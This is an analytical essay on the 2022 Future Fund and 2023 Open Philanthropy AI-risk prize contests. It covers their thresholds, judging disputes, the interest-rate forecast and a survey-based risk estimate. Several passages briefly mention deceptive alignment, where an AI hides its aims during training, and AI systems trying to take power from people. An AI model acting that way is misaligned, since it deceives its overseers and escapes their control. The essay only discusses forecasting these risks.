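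Beckstead relied on Carlsmith's six-step estimate for the 15%. He thought Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable but the result was perhaps somewhat low. Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build sufficiently capable systems by 2070. The other five steps multiply to about 8%, roughly half of Beckstead's figure. Persuading him to adopt Carlsmith's original numbers would therefore have brought him within about a percentage point of a $500,000 prize. The comparison is not exact, because Carlsmith's catastrophe has to happen by 2070, while the fund's deadline applied only to the arrival of AGI.

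His timelines combined several rough models. He had long believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. He took Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 as the best version of a calculation that ignores the details of AI research. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades and was less sure about later ones. He was extremely uncertain how much computation AGI would need, so he gave equal probability to each tenfold increase between what a brain uses and a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used. He was impressed enough by progress in deep learning that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he found no argument for such an early date persuasive enough to move far from the other models.

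The result was a yearly probability about twice as high at the start of the century as at the end, with a long tail after 2100. The published numbers fit this description well. If the chance starts at slightly over 1% a year and falls in a straight line to half that by 2100, it adds up to just under 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The same line gives about 41% by 2070, and multiplying that by 15% gives a chance of about 6% that AGI arrives by 2070 and ends in catastrophe.

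Beckstead cited no platform median, market price or expert survey for any of these figures. He cited Open Philanthropy's reports heavily because he thought they were good and knew them well.

### The thresholds as odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much evidence an entrant needed. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A credence of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176, and a credence of 35% means odds of 35 to 65, or 0.538. To move Beckstead from 15% to 35%, an entrant needed evidence about 3.1 times as likely if AGI leads to catastrophe as if it does not.

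| Proposition | Change in credence | Change in odds | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI by 2070 | 15% to 7% | divided by 2.3 | $500,000 |
| | 15% to 35% | multiplied by 3.1 | $500,000 |
| | 15% to 3% | divided by 5.7 | $1.5 million |
| | 15% to 75% | multiplied by 17 | $1.5 million |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 10% | divided by 2.3 | $500,000 |
| | 20% to 45% | multiplied by 3.3 | $500,000 |
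| | 20% to 3% | divided by 8.1 | $1.5 million |
| | 20% to 75% | multiplied by 12 | $1.5 million |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% to 30% | divided by 3.5 | $500,000 |

People arguing that AI was more dangerous, or closer, needed stronger evidence to win the same money than people arguing the opposite. The difference was largest for the top prize on catastrophe, where an optimist had to halve Beckstead's odds about two and a half times, for about $600,000 per halving, and a pessimist had to double them slightly more than four times, for about $370,000 per doubling. The top prize on AGI by 2043 required about three halvings or 3.6 doublings.

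Beckstead and colleagues set the thresholds where a new credence would significantly change their thinking, so there was no particular reason for the thresholds to require equally strong evidence. They paid only for large changes because those would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for their grants. But someone comparing the two $1.5 million prizes could easily have missed that one required evidence three times as strong as the other.

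### The limit on expected changes of mind

Beckstead could not consistently expect the contest to raise his credence, because a consistent reasoner's possible future credences, each weighted by its probability, must average out to the present one. If he thought that in three months he would probably have good reasons for a credence of 35%, and saw no offsetting chance of finding good reasons to go lower, he should have raised his credence straight away.

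This rule limits how likely Beckstead could think each prize was. Suppose he gave probability *p* to ending at 35% or higher. Even if his credence fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least 35% × *p*. The average has to equal 15%, so *p* can be at most 15/35, or 43%. Likewise, he could give at most a 20% chance (15/75) to ever reaching 75%. For AGI by 2043, the limits are 44% for reaching 45% and 27% for reaching 75%.

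The maximum probability of a downward move is much higher. Beckstead could have been up to 91% sure of falling to 7%, if he expected to become certain of catastrophe in the other 9% of cases. In a less extreme case, if he had been sure of ending at exactly 7% or 35%, he would have had to see a 71% chance of ending at 7% and a 29% chance of ending at 35%, because the upward move is larger and so had to be less likely.

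None of this limits what other people could expect. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% will naturally expect good evidence to raise Beckstead's estimate. But if he trusted such people's forecasts of his opinions, he would have to adjust his own estimate to reflect them immediately. According to Beckstead, some markets on the prediction site Manifold concerned whether anyone would win. As a hypothetical example, if traders had put a 60% chance on his credence reaching 35%, and he believed them, it should already have been at least 21%.

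The prizes also affected what kind of evidence Beckstead would see. An entrant hoping to move his probability past a threshold had no reason to mention contrary evidence. If a clever writer could produce an equally persuasive essay whether or not AI was dangerous, the essay should barely change anyone's mind. Jay Bailey, who saw the same temptation in himself, planned to write down his own probabilities before he looked at the fund's.

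### When a prize is worth its cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fund will give $200 million to either AI safety or pandemic prevention. If the risk from AI is 15%, a dollar for AI safety does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar for pandemic prevention, and this ratio is proportional to the risk. At a 10% risk, a dollar does the same amount of good in either cause, and at 7%, a dollar for AI safety does only 0.7 times as much good as one for pandemic prevention.

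If the fund puts the risk from AI at 15%, it gives everything to AI safety. If an entrant rightly persuades it that the risk is 7%, it gives everything to pandemics instead, which does as much extra good as another $60 million for pandemics would. The $500,000 prize costs less than 1% of that. If the fund also has to pay $195,000 in minimum prizes and $1 million for staff and judges, the contest needs just over a 2% chance of producing this result to be worth running.

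That conclusion depends heavily on how much money moves. A real fund would probably shift only part of its budget, because it would fund the best projects in each cause first. If it shifted $20 million, the gain would be $6 million, and the contest would need a chance of about 22%. The fund would also owe $500,000 for an argument that raised the credence to 35%, even though that argument would be worth nothing here because all the money already goes to AI safety.

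The fund could also be persuaded by a bad argument. If the risk really is 15%, moving the $200 million to pandemics loses the equivalent of $100 million. The fund gains on average only if it is right to be persuaded more than five times in eight.

### The superforecaster jury

The fund's own staff would judge the entries, which gave them a conflict of interest. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would be willing to call that spending a mistake. They therefore asked the firm Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters to judge independently.

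The panel would look for entries that had not received a prize but deserved one, for instance because they had sufficiently changed the superforecasters' own credences. For each of the three propositions, it could award $200,000 or more to one entrant whom the fund had refused a threshold prize. It could also add prizes of $15,000 to $200,000 in the smaller categories. It could not award the full threshold prizes, so an entrant who convinced the superforecasters but not the fund might get 40% of a $500,000 prize or 13% of a $1.5 million one.

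The fund called the panel "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". Jurors need not be experts in the subject of a trial, but they should have no stake in the result. The fund acknowledged in its announcement that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions. The panel could be a good check on the fund's fairness even if its members were no better than Beckstead at estimating the risk.

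A jury that started from very different credences would also have had trouble applying the rules. If the superforecasters already put the risk at 2%, an excellent argument that it was below 3% might not change their minds, so they would have had to judge how much it should move someone who started at 15%. They would also see only some of the entries that forum readers had upvoted or nominated. The philosopher David Thorstad suggested instead putting someone less worried about AI, perhaps one of the superforecasters, on the main judging panel. Another reader, Guy Raveh, doubted that anybody is predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty outside their expertise.

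### Objections to the contest

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. The most popular answer came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He had started writing a case for a higher risk but did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs on which their disagreement depended. Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's report and asked for reasons to change its probabilities, or for another set of steps with probabilities attached. That answer was usable for the risk of catastrophe but less useful for timelines, where Beckstead had blended several intuitions and said he did not know what would change his mind.

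The pseudonymous reader nostalgebraist thought that experts would want to know why earlier criticism had failed. Some of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had been harsh about Davidson's work. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser doubted that the evidence justified any precise probability. The economist Robin Hanson thought Davidson's model was least reliable for early dates, its main output. Another economist, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive economic growth at about 0%. Davidson replied that he had answered each review and that the reviews were kinder overall than the quotations suggested. He also said that the critics of his timelines had mostly objected to his precision rather than called his estimate too high.

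Davidson had a point about the direction of the criticism, but this also shows a weakness in the contest. Someone who thought no precise number was justified could not move Beckstead from 15% to 7%, so the most they could hope to win was the $200,000 for a standard critique.

Other good arguments had even less chance of a prize. Michael Dickens pointed out that the fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but offered no prize for showing this. Dickens also thought it would be very hard to lower Beckstead's 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change Beckstead's estimate of the cost of a solution by a factor of ten. In a simple calculation, either change would have the same effect on the value of a grant. Beckstead answered that the contest was an experiment, and that the fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge cleanly.

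Nuño Sempere, a founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, disliked the thresholds themselves. He worried that if two entries each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold, neither might win, or only the one Beckstead read last. Sempere proposed paying a fixed amount for each doubling or halving of the odds, so that honest writers could earn something for all the evidence they reported, on both sides. The fund's rules did allow it, at its discretion, to share a prize between entries that together crossed a threshold.

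Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on existential risk, defended larger rewards for larger changes. He imagined a funder who thinks short and long timelines equally likely and splits its money equally between projects suited to each. If it raises its probability of short timelines to 51%, it moves 1% of its money and each dollar moved does about 1% more good, for a total gain of about 0.01%. If it raises the probability to 60%, it moves about 10% of its money and each dollar moved does about 10% more good, for a total gain of about 1%. A change ten times as large is therefore worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that this might be right about the value to the fund, but he thought a scheme that pays for information would be harder to game than one that pays for changed minds.

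Pablo Stafforini added that an argument could be valuable without changing Beckstead's credence. If it made Beckstead more confident that 15% would survive further scrutiny, he might reasonably spend more of the fund's money now. Beckstead agreed this was reasonable, but said that a prize for such arguments would be hard to explain simply, and that seeing the best opposing arguments was the main way to make his views more robust anyway.

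Several people worried about who would enter and whose work the fund would read. Linch Zhang thought three months was long enough for people who already had an unpublished argument, but too short for anyone to discover a new one. Beckstead told another reader that entries didn't have to be long to be convincing, but that helps only people who already know what they want to write.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the announcement's style and citations would put off outsiders. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller defended posting on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, saying votes and comments there would help judges sort through hundreds of entries. Raveh answered that the experts on those forums mostly shared the fund's views already. The rules also allowed people to post elsewhere and fill in a form.

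Forum votes turned out to be an erratic guide. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an entry by a writer called porby, has 14 points in the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) and 325 in LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*. LessWrong has a different readership, but a judge who relied on the EA Forum score could easily have skipped an essay that LessWrong readers rated among the best.

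*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (Emrik, 2022) raised the broader objection that the prizes might draw people away from making AI safe and towards predicting whether it would be. A perfect forecast does not itself reduce the risk. Emrik also suspected that research on forecasting questions runs into diminishing returns sooner than research on solutions, and that working on the problem teaches people more about forecasting than forecasting teaches them about the problem. A working technical solution to AI safety would have lowered Beckstead's first credence, so in principle it could have won the same prize.

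Misha Yagudin, another founder of Samotsvety, replied that the information was unusually valuable to the Future Fund, which might decide to work almost exclusively on AI if somebody proved that the risk was very high. Sempere added that forecasting can also reveal that a problem matters less than people thought. By the next day Emrik partly disagreed with the original post and thought that the details of a case would usually outweigh the post's general arguments. The discussion did not refute the narrower claim that forecasting is a poor use of time for people who would choose the same work at any probability they are likely to reach. The Future Fund said it was not in that position.

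### What other forecasters believed

The FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund, had already asked for a crowd forecast. Samotsvety (2022) published its answers on 9 September, two weeks before the contest opened. Eleven members answered. Lifland, who compiled the forecasts, dropped the highest and lowest for each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. He also calculated separate figures for five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group. The fund's staff belonged to the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good with limited resources.

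| Question | Beckstead | Samotsvety, all 11 | The five less engaged members | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI by 2070 | 15% | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 20% | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Samotsvety gave higher probabilities than Beckstead on every question, and its 38% for catastrophe was above his threshold of 35%. The wording differed, though. Samotsvety included every existential catastrophe that AI might cause, while the fund counted only those from loss of control. Lifland thought this difference was worth considering, though he put most of his own probability on loss of control. Samotsvety's less engaged members also gave a much lower figure. Even so, a funder that adopted Samotsvety's combined forecast would have started the contest at about the probability an essay had to move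 it to in order to win $500,000.

It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether the forecast influenced Beckstead. He may have read it and given it little weight, or he may have raised his credence after reading it. For example, someone who began at 5% and gave Samotsvety's 38% equal weight, using the geometric mean of odds, would end up at 15%. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing what he believed before he saw the forecast.

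He had some reason to be cautious. The forecasters had no time to explain their answers, so he could check only the numbers. Most of them had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, which was also his own main source. The range from 4% to 98% also suggests that the choice of forecasters mattered a great deal.

Lifland's advice about whom to trust matched what Beckstead did. Lifland most trusted individuals with good judgment who had thought about AI risk for a long time, naming Cotra and Carlsmith. He ranked Samotsvety second and superforecasters third, though he admitted he might be biased. He gave Metaculus little weight because its rewards encouraged people to forecast quickly on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting on AI there had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report.

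Readers wondered why Samotsvety's numbers were so far from those on Metaculus. In the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, one person answered that Lifland alone had been about as accurate on Metaculus as the whole community, and expected the group to do comfortably better. Lifland's record is good, but it does not come from questions about catastrophe.

### The collapse

Some people wrote entries quickly. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the researcher Katja Grace, has the highest score on LessWrong's list. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, low enough to win the $1.5 million prize if Beckstead had adopted it. Bates argued that averages mislead when the probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

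Beckstead could have accepted that last claim and kept his 15%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1%, and a 40% chance that it is 36%. The risk is then probably below 3%, but the fair odds for a bet on catastrophe still come from the average, which is 15%. Since the fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds, Bates had to persuade it that the dangerous worlds were unlikely, or less dangerous than it thought.

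No one learned how the judges would have assessed this, because the Future Fund's staff had resigned by 11 November, seven weeks into a contest planned to last thirteen. A reader asked that day whether anyone would still evaluate the entries. David Johnston posted an unfinished essay the same day with "aborted WIP" (work in progress) in its title, according to the EA Forum's list. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid and that he was sad about the disruption to contestants.

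Without the prizes, observers lost an unusual chance to watch a funder change its mind. The fund had published its probabilities in advance, so awarding a threshold prize would have publicly acknowledged that one of them had moved a long way. Observers would still have had to check later grants to see whether its funding had changed too. Beckstead encouraged people to save their work for a 2023 contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes and which Open Philanthropy (2023) called the "spiritual successor" to his own.

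## 2023: Open Philanthropy's contest without thresholds

Open Philanthropy launched its own contest in March 2023, without the prize thresholds the Future Fund had used. Open Philanthropy (2023) promised $225,000 to the six essays that did most to inform a panel of its staff, split into two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. The top prize was one-thirtieth of the Future Fund's $1.5 million. But the Future Fund had guaranteed only about $195,000 in total, so the new contest was slightly more generous to entrants who had no hope of shifting anyone's estimate past a threshold.

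Open Philanthropy kept two of the Future Fund's questions almost unchanged: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of catastrophe from loss of control over AGI if it arrives by 2070. Each essay had to answer one of them, and the deadline was 31 May. Anything first published since the Future Fund announced its prizes was eligible, because Open Philanthropy hoped people would share work they had begun for the earlier contest.

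An essay could inform a judge by changing their central estimate, changing the shape of their probability distribution, or clarifying a concept or crux so that they had a better idea what to research next. A judge who keeps a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, but moves most of that probability into the next five years, should prefer different grants, even though the change would not count toward a threshold on the central estimate.

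Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), judges were to score each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. Changing a judge's beliefs about whether AGI would arrive by 2043, or about the threat from AGI, counted for 67% of the total, and clarifying the underlying concepts counted for 33%. An essay with 9 points for changing beliefs and 3 for clarifying concepts would score 7.0, while one with 5 and 9 would score 6.3.

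The six essays with the highest scores won, however small the changes behind those scores. Unlike a threshold prize, an Open Philanthropy prize shows only that the judges scored an essay higher than most others.

### The panel's ranges

Open Philanthropy also published a range of credences from its panel, where Beckstead had published his own:

| Question | Beckstead's credence | His thresholds for $500,000 | Open Philanthropy's panel |
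|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | about 10% to 45% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | about 5% to 50% |

On AGI by 2043, the panel's estimates ranged from 10% to 45%, about a sevenfold difference in odds. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 to anyone who moved Beckstead to either end of that range. On catastrophe, the panel's estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, a 19-fold difference in odds and a wider range than the gap between Beckstead's thresholds. The panel members worked for the same foundation and could read the same in-house reports, so more reports of that kind seemed unlikely to bring them closer to agreement.

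A single average would have hidden this, and could also have hidden the effect of a good essay. If an essay persuaded every judge that the chance of AGI by 2043 was 25%, the most sceptical judge's credence would more than double and the most convinced judge's would fall by almost half, but the panel's average might hardly change.

Multiplying the two answers widens the differences. A judge at the bottom of both ranges would put the chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and ends in catastrophe at about 0.5%, and a judge at the top of both would put it at about 22%, assuming the danger is the same whether AGI arrives by 2043 or by 2070. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the same judges were at the same end of both ranges, or how many were near each end. The panel included staff from Open Philanthropy's global health team as well as its longtermist team, which may explain some of the spread.

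Some of the variation in estimates of catastrophe may also have arisen because people meant different things by the word. David Johnston, who had entered the Future Fund's contest, asked whether a future would count if it was merely much worse than it could have been. Jason Schukraft, who ran the new contest with Peter Favaloro, answered that this was debatable and that entrants could stick to more recognisable catastrophes, such as extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Beckstead had explicitly counted a future that wasted most of humanity's potential. Another reader pointed out that the question set a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe.

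### The dispute over the judges

All the judges were employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy, with up to eight in the final round. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) posted the rules on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. David Thorstad then asked them to include judges from outside the organisation. He had also wanted a more sceptical judge for the Future Fund's prizes.

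Thorstad thought Open Philanthropy had strong and unusual views about AI. He cited research on group deliberation to argue that like-minded people who discuss a subject together tend towards groupthink and extreme opinions, especially if they chose to join the group and talk mostly online. He expected that a contest judged by insiders would mainly confirm the group's views and probably not change them much.

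Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink and had considered outside judges. He decided against them because the contest was meant to change the staff's thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. He conceded that most entries would probably come from people with the same basic worldview, and that the judges might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style.

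Larks, a forum member, defended the decision by imagining a social conservative on the panel. The winner might be an essay that appealed to her with arguments Open Philanthropy's staff found worthless, and Open Philanthropy would have learned nothing. Larks thought Open Philanthropy would do better to hire people with varied views and invite varied entries. Thorstad replied that this would produce arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling, whereas the aim should be arguments that *are* compelling.

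David Mathers, another reader, agreed with Thorstad and went further, suggesting that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse group if that group was more likely to be right than its staff. When Mathers asked what a better procedure would look like, Thorstad described an ordinary scientific prize, with one or two judges from the foundation and the rest mostly leading researchers, at least six months for original work, entries of normal research length, and blind review. Open Philanthropy allowed less than three months and promised blind grading only for the first screening. It warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with, though at least one winning essay was much longer.

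Both sides had a good argument, but for different purposes. Only the staff could report whether an essay had changed their minds, but their report could not show whether they were right to change them. If an essay left them unmoved, the report also could not show whether the essay was weak or the staff were stubborn. A separate panel of outsiders could have scored the same finalists without deciding who won. If the outsiders had consistently given high scores to an essay that the staff dismissed, the staff would have had a reason to read it again.

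### The six winners

Schukraft (2023) reported the results on 30 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. About one in 22 of the 135 submissions won a prize. The two winners based on collective judgments were *AGI and the EMH*, which won a first prize, and *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, which won a third prize.

The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that the sudden rise of human abilities is no evidence that AI abilities will jump similarly, because it depended on details of evolution that AI training does not share. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while concealing other aims, has less than a 1% chance of arising by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for an essay that based its starting probabilities for AI catastrophe and takeover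 on classes of comparable events. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably existentially safe.

Ted Sanders, an entrant who had written about timelines, was disappointed that five of the six winning entries were about risk. He had expected three winners on each question, but when he reread the rules, he found no promise of this. He would have liked to know beforehand if the judges were more interested in safety.

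The list of winners counts against part of Thorstad's prediction. Schukraft described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, so the panel had not simply rewarded people for agreeing with it. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and they sometimes liked a crisp case for a conclusion they rejected, because it made the disagreement easier to discuss. Schukraft could easily imagine another reasonable panel choosing other winners.

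### A forecast from interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used interest rates to try to infer what financial markets expected from AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the idea that prices already reflect public information and nobody can expect to beat the market systematically.

People who expect to die next year have no reason to save. Neither do people who expect to be fabulously rich. If many people expected either outcome from AI, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. Economists write this as

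r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they may not live to see it. Economic growth is *g*, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to being poor now and rich later. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, which Davidson had used to define explosive growth, gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%.

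That example treats explosive growth as certain. For a more realistic estimate, Chow and colleagues used Cotra's updated timelines, which give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They used Beckstead's 15% estimate for the chance that transformative AI leads to extinction, and assumed 30% growth otherwise. Their model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI.

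A simpler calculation gives a similar difference. On those timelines, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years is about 63%. Suppose savings are worthless in every future where it arrives by then, because the saver is either dead or too rich to need them. A bond is then useful in only 37% of futures, so it has to pay back 2.7 times as much to be equally attractive. Over 30 years, that takes about 3.4 percentage points of extra interest a year, close to the model's 3.1.

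This also explains why the model is almost useless for the contest's second question. Death and great wealth both remove the reason to save, so raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Timelines matter far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
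| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The first three rows correspond to the Future Fund's lower threshold, its stated credence and its upper threshold. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets decisively rejected timelines of ten years or less, and did not expect timelines as short as Cotra's either. Their evidence against Beckstead's 20% is much weaker. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model's rate is 1.2 points higher than the actual rate, which they attribute to the model's simplicity. That error is slightly larger than the effect of a 20% chance.

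They also looked for the relationship in past data. In America, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years, though the periods overlap and they ran no formal tests. They found almost no data on interest rates and the risk of extinction. Their best evidence was about individuals. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

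Chow and colleagues argued that either AGI is probably far away or markets are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. If real interest rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated American inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone betting against it would gain accordingly. Philanthropists could also borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety immediately. In an extreme case, a donor who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5.

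Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and former trader, rejected the idea that interest rates contain a forecast about AI. Almost everyone with money trades assets whose value depends on interest rates, and the few people who bet on AI control almost none of that money. He thought the rest had never estimated the probability of transformative AI, rather than having judged it to be low. The few who did expect it could find better trades than betting on interest rates, such as buying shares in AI companies. When the essay won, Mowshowitz wrote that he still stood by this criticism almost word for word and did not understand why the judges had rated the essay so highly.

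Sanders thought calling the essay refuted was too strong. Investors have a strong financial incentive to be right, so he counted their indifference as some evidence against AGI arriving soon. In his own entry, he had looked at the people running AI companies, who are better informed than investors. If they had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years, that would be worth about $10 trillion, and he saw nothing close to that scale in their hiring, investment or valuations. He also noted that Google had more people working on advertising than on AGI.

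The disagreement is about whether enough investors had considered transformative AI. If they would have ignored AI whether or not it was about to transform the economy, a rate of 1.6% is equally likely in both cases and, by Bayes' rule, should not change anyone's odds of such a transformation. If enough of them had considered the possibility and rejected it, the low rate should lower those odds somewhat. Interest rates alone cannot show which is true. A prediction market on AGI would at least attract traders who had thought about the question.

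Other critics doubted that investors who expected AGI would push interest rates up. In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) argued that a bet on short timelines ties up investors' money until it is worthless to them, because by then they are either dead or too rich to need it. This objection weakens the case for betting but not for borrowing, since a borrower can spend the money immediately.

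Matthew Barnett, another reader, thought interest rates might even fall. Investors who heard that transformative AI was coming might save more, because they expected to live longer or feared missing the chance to become extremely rich. More savings would mean more money to lend and lower rates. Linch Zhang found this more interesting than the other rebuttals. Most of those relied on markets being inefficient about AI, which was already one of the essay's two options. If Barnett was right, low rates might not force a choice between the two.

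Barnett nevertheless thought the essay was valuable because it tested an apparently obvious belief against a precise prediction. His main reason for agreeing that investors did not expect transformative AI soon was that they so rarely talked about explosive growth in public, and this informal evidence had shifted his credences more than the essay had. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* likewise thought that investors' beliefs about AGI could not simply be read from interest rates, but that low rates were still evidence that most investors did not expect AGI soon.

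Later data did not support the simple version of the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one Chow and colleagues used, this means the releases coincided with investors lowering their growth expectations. But Barnett's argument would predict roughly the same fall if the releases made investors more optimistic, so the fall does not settle what investors believed.

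### The "Dissolving" calculation

Bates wrote *"Dissolving" AI Risk* for the Future Fund's contest, and the essay's 1.6% chance of catastrophe comes from a small crowd forecast. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered a survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's report, on the assumption that AGI exists:

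| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

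These averages multiply to 18.7%, slightly higher than Beckstead's 15%. When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity has not found alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, Bates's spreadsheet picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies those answers together instead of multiplying averages. A single result can therefore combine one person's view of how hard safety is with another's view of whether humanity could regain control. Bates repeated the process 5,000 times.

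Low answers affect the results more than high ones. Five answers of 80% multiply to 33%. A sixth answer of 10% lowers the result to 3.3%, but a sixth answer of 100% leaves it at 33%. About half of Bates's results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

In the comments on the winners' announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean, 9.7%. Sanders pointed out that answers of 0% cause a problem for a geometric mean. Bates had avoided this problem by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

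Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI forecasting, defended the geometric mean of odds, which he said had the best record for combining forecasts of complex events. He thought the ordinary mean gave too much weight to people with high estimates. If one expert in ten is certain of disaster, for example, the mean cannot be below 10%. But Bates describes the results as different worlds we might live in, so the fair betting odds still come from the ordinary mean.

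Sevilla considered treating the steps as independent a bigger problem than the choice of average. People who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about others, and mixing different people's answers at random removes this correlation. Suppose one respondent answers 20% for each of six steps and another answers 90%. Their overall estimates are about 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two, the mean result is 2.8%, because it rarely picks the optimist for all six steps.

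Bates had listed correlated answers as a weakness of the method. When a reader of the essay suggested keeping each respondent's six answers together, Bates calculated those figures too:

| Method | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | about 17% | about 2.3% |

The same survey can therefore support a figure below the Future Fund's 3% threshold or one slightly above Beckstead's original credence. Most of the difference comes from the choice of average, but mixing the answers also cuts the ordinary mean almost in half. Bates thought the correlations were too small to change the essay's conclusion about how risk is distributed, and the geometric means are fairly close. A funder that wants fair betting odds has more reason to use the 17%.

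The survey also had limits that averaging the responses could not fix. Bates acknowledged that it measured the beliefs of people already interested in AI risk, and that respondents had interpreted some questions differently.

Bates thought that most projects worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding afterwards, because even a 1.6% chance of such a disaster is high and there were still many cheap ways to reduce it. Bates recommended spending more to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. The most useful question to study was whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power. Self-described experts put the chance of failure at that step at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and this gap accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

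### The effect on Open Philanthropy's views

Chris Leong, the first to comment on the results, guessed from the list of winners that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and asked by how much. Schukraft replied that the organisation did not have a single view, and that even for the judges, he would not interpret the winning essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the panel had been looking for the best challenges to its worldview.

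This fits the other half of Thorstad's prediction, that the contest would not change the group's views much. It does not show that he was right about the cause, because weak essays, or good essays whose arguments the judges already knew, would have produced the same result. Several commenters thought some of the winning essays were poor, and Stein-Perlman worried that Open Philanthropy's prizes would lead people to take them more seriously than they deserved.

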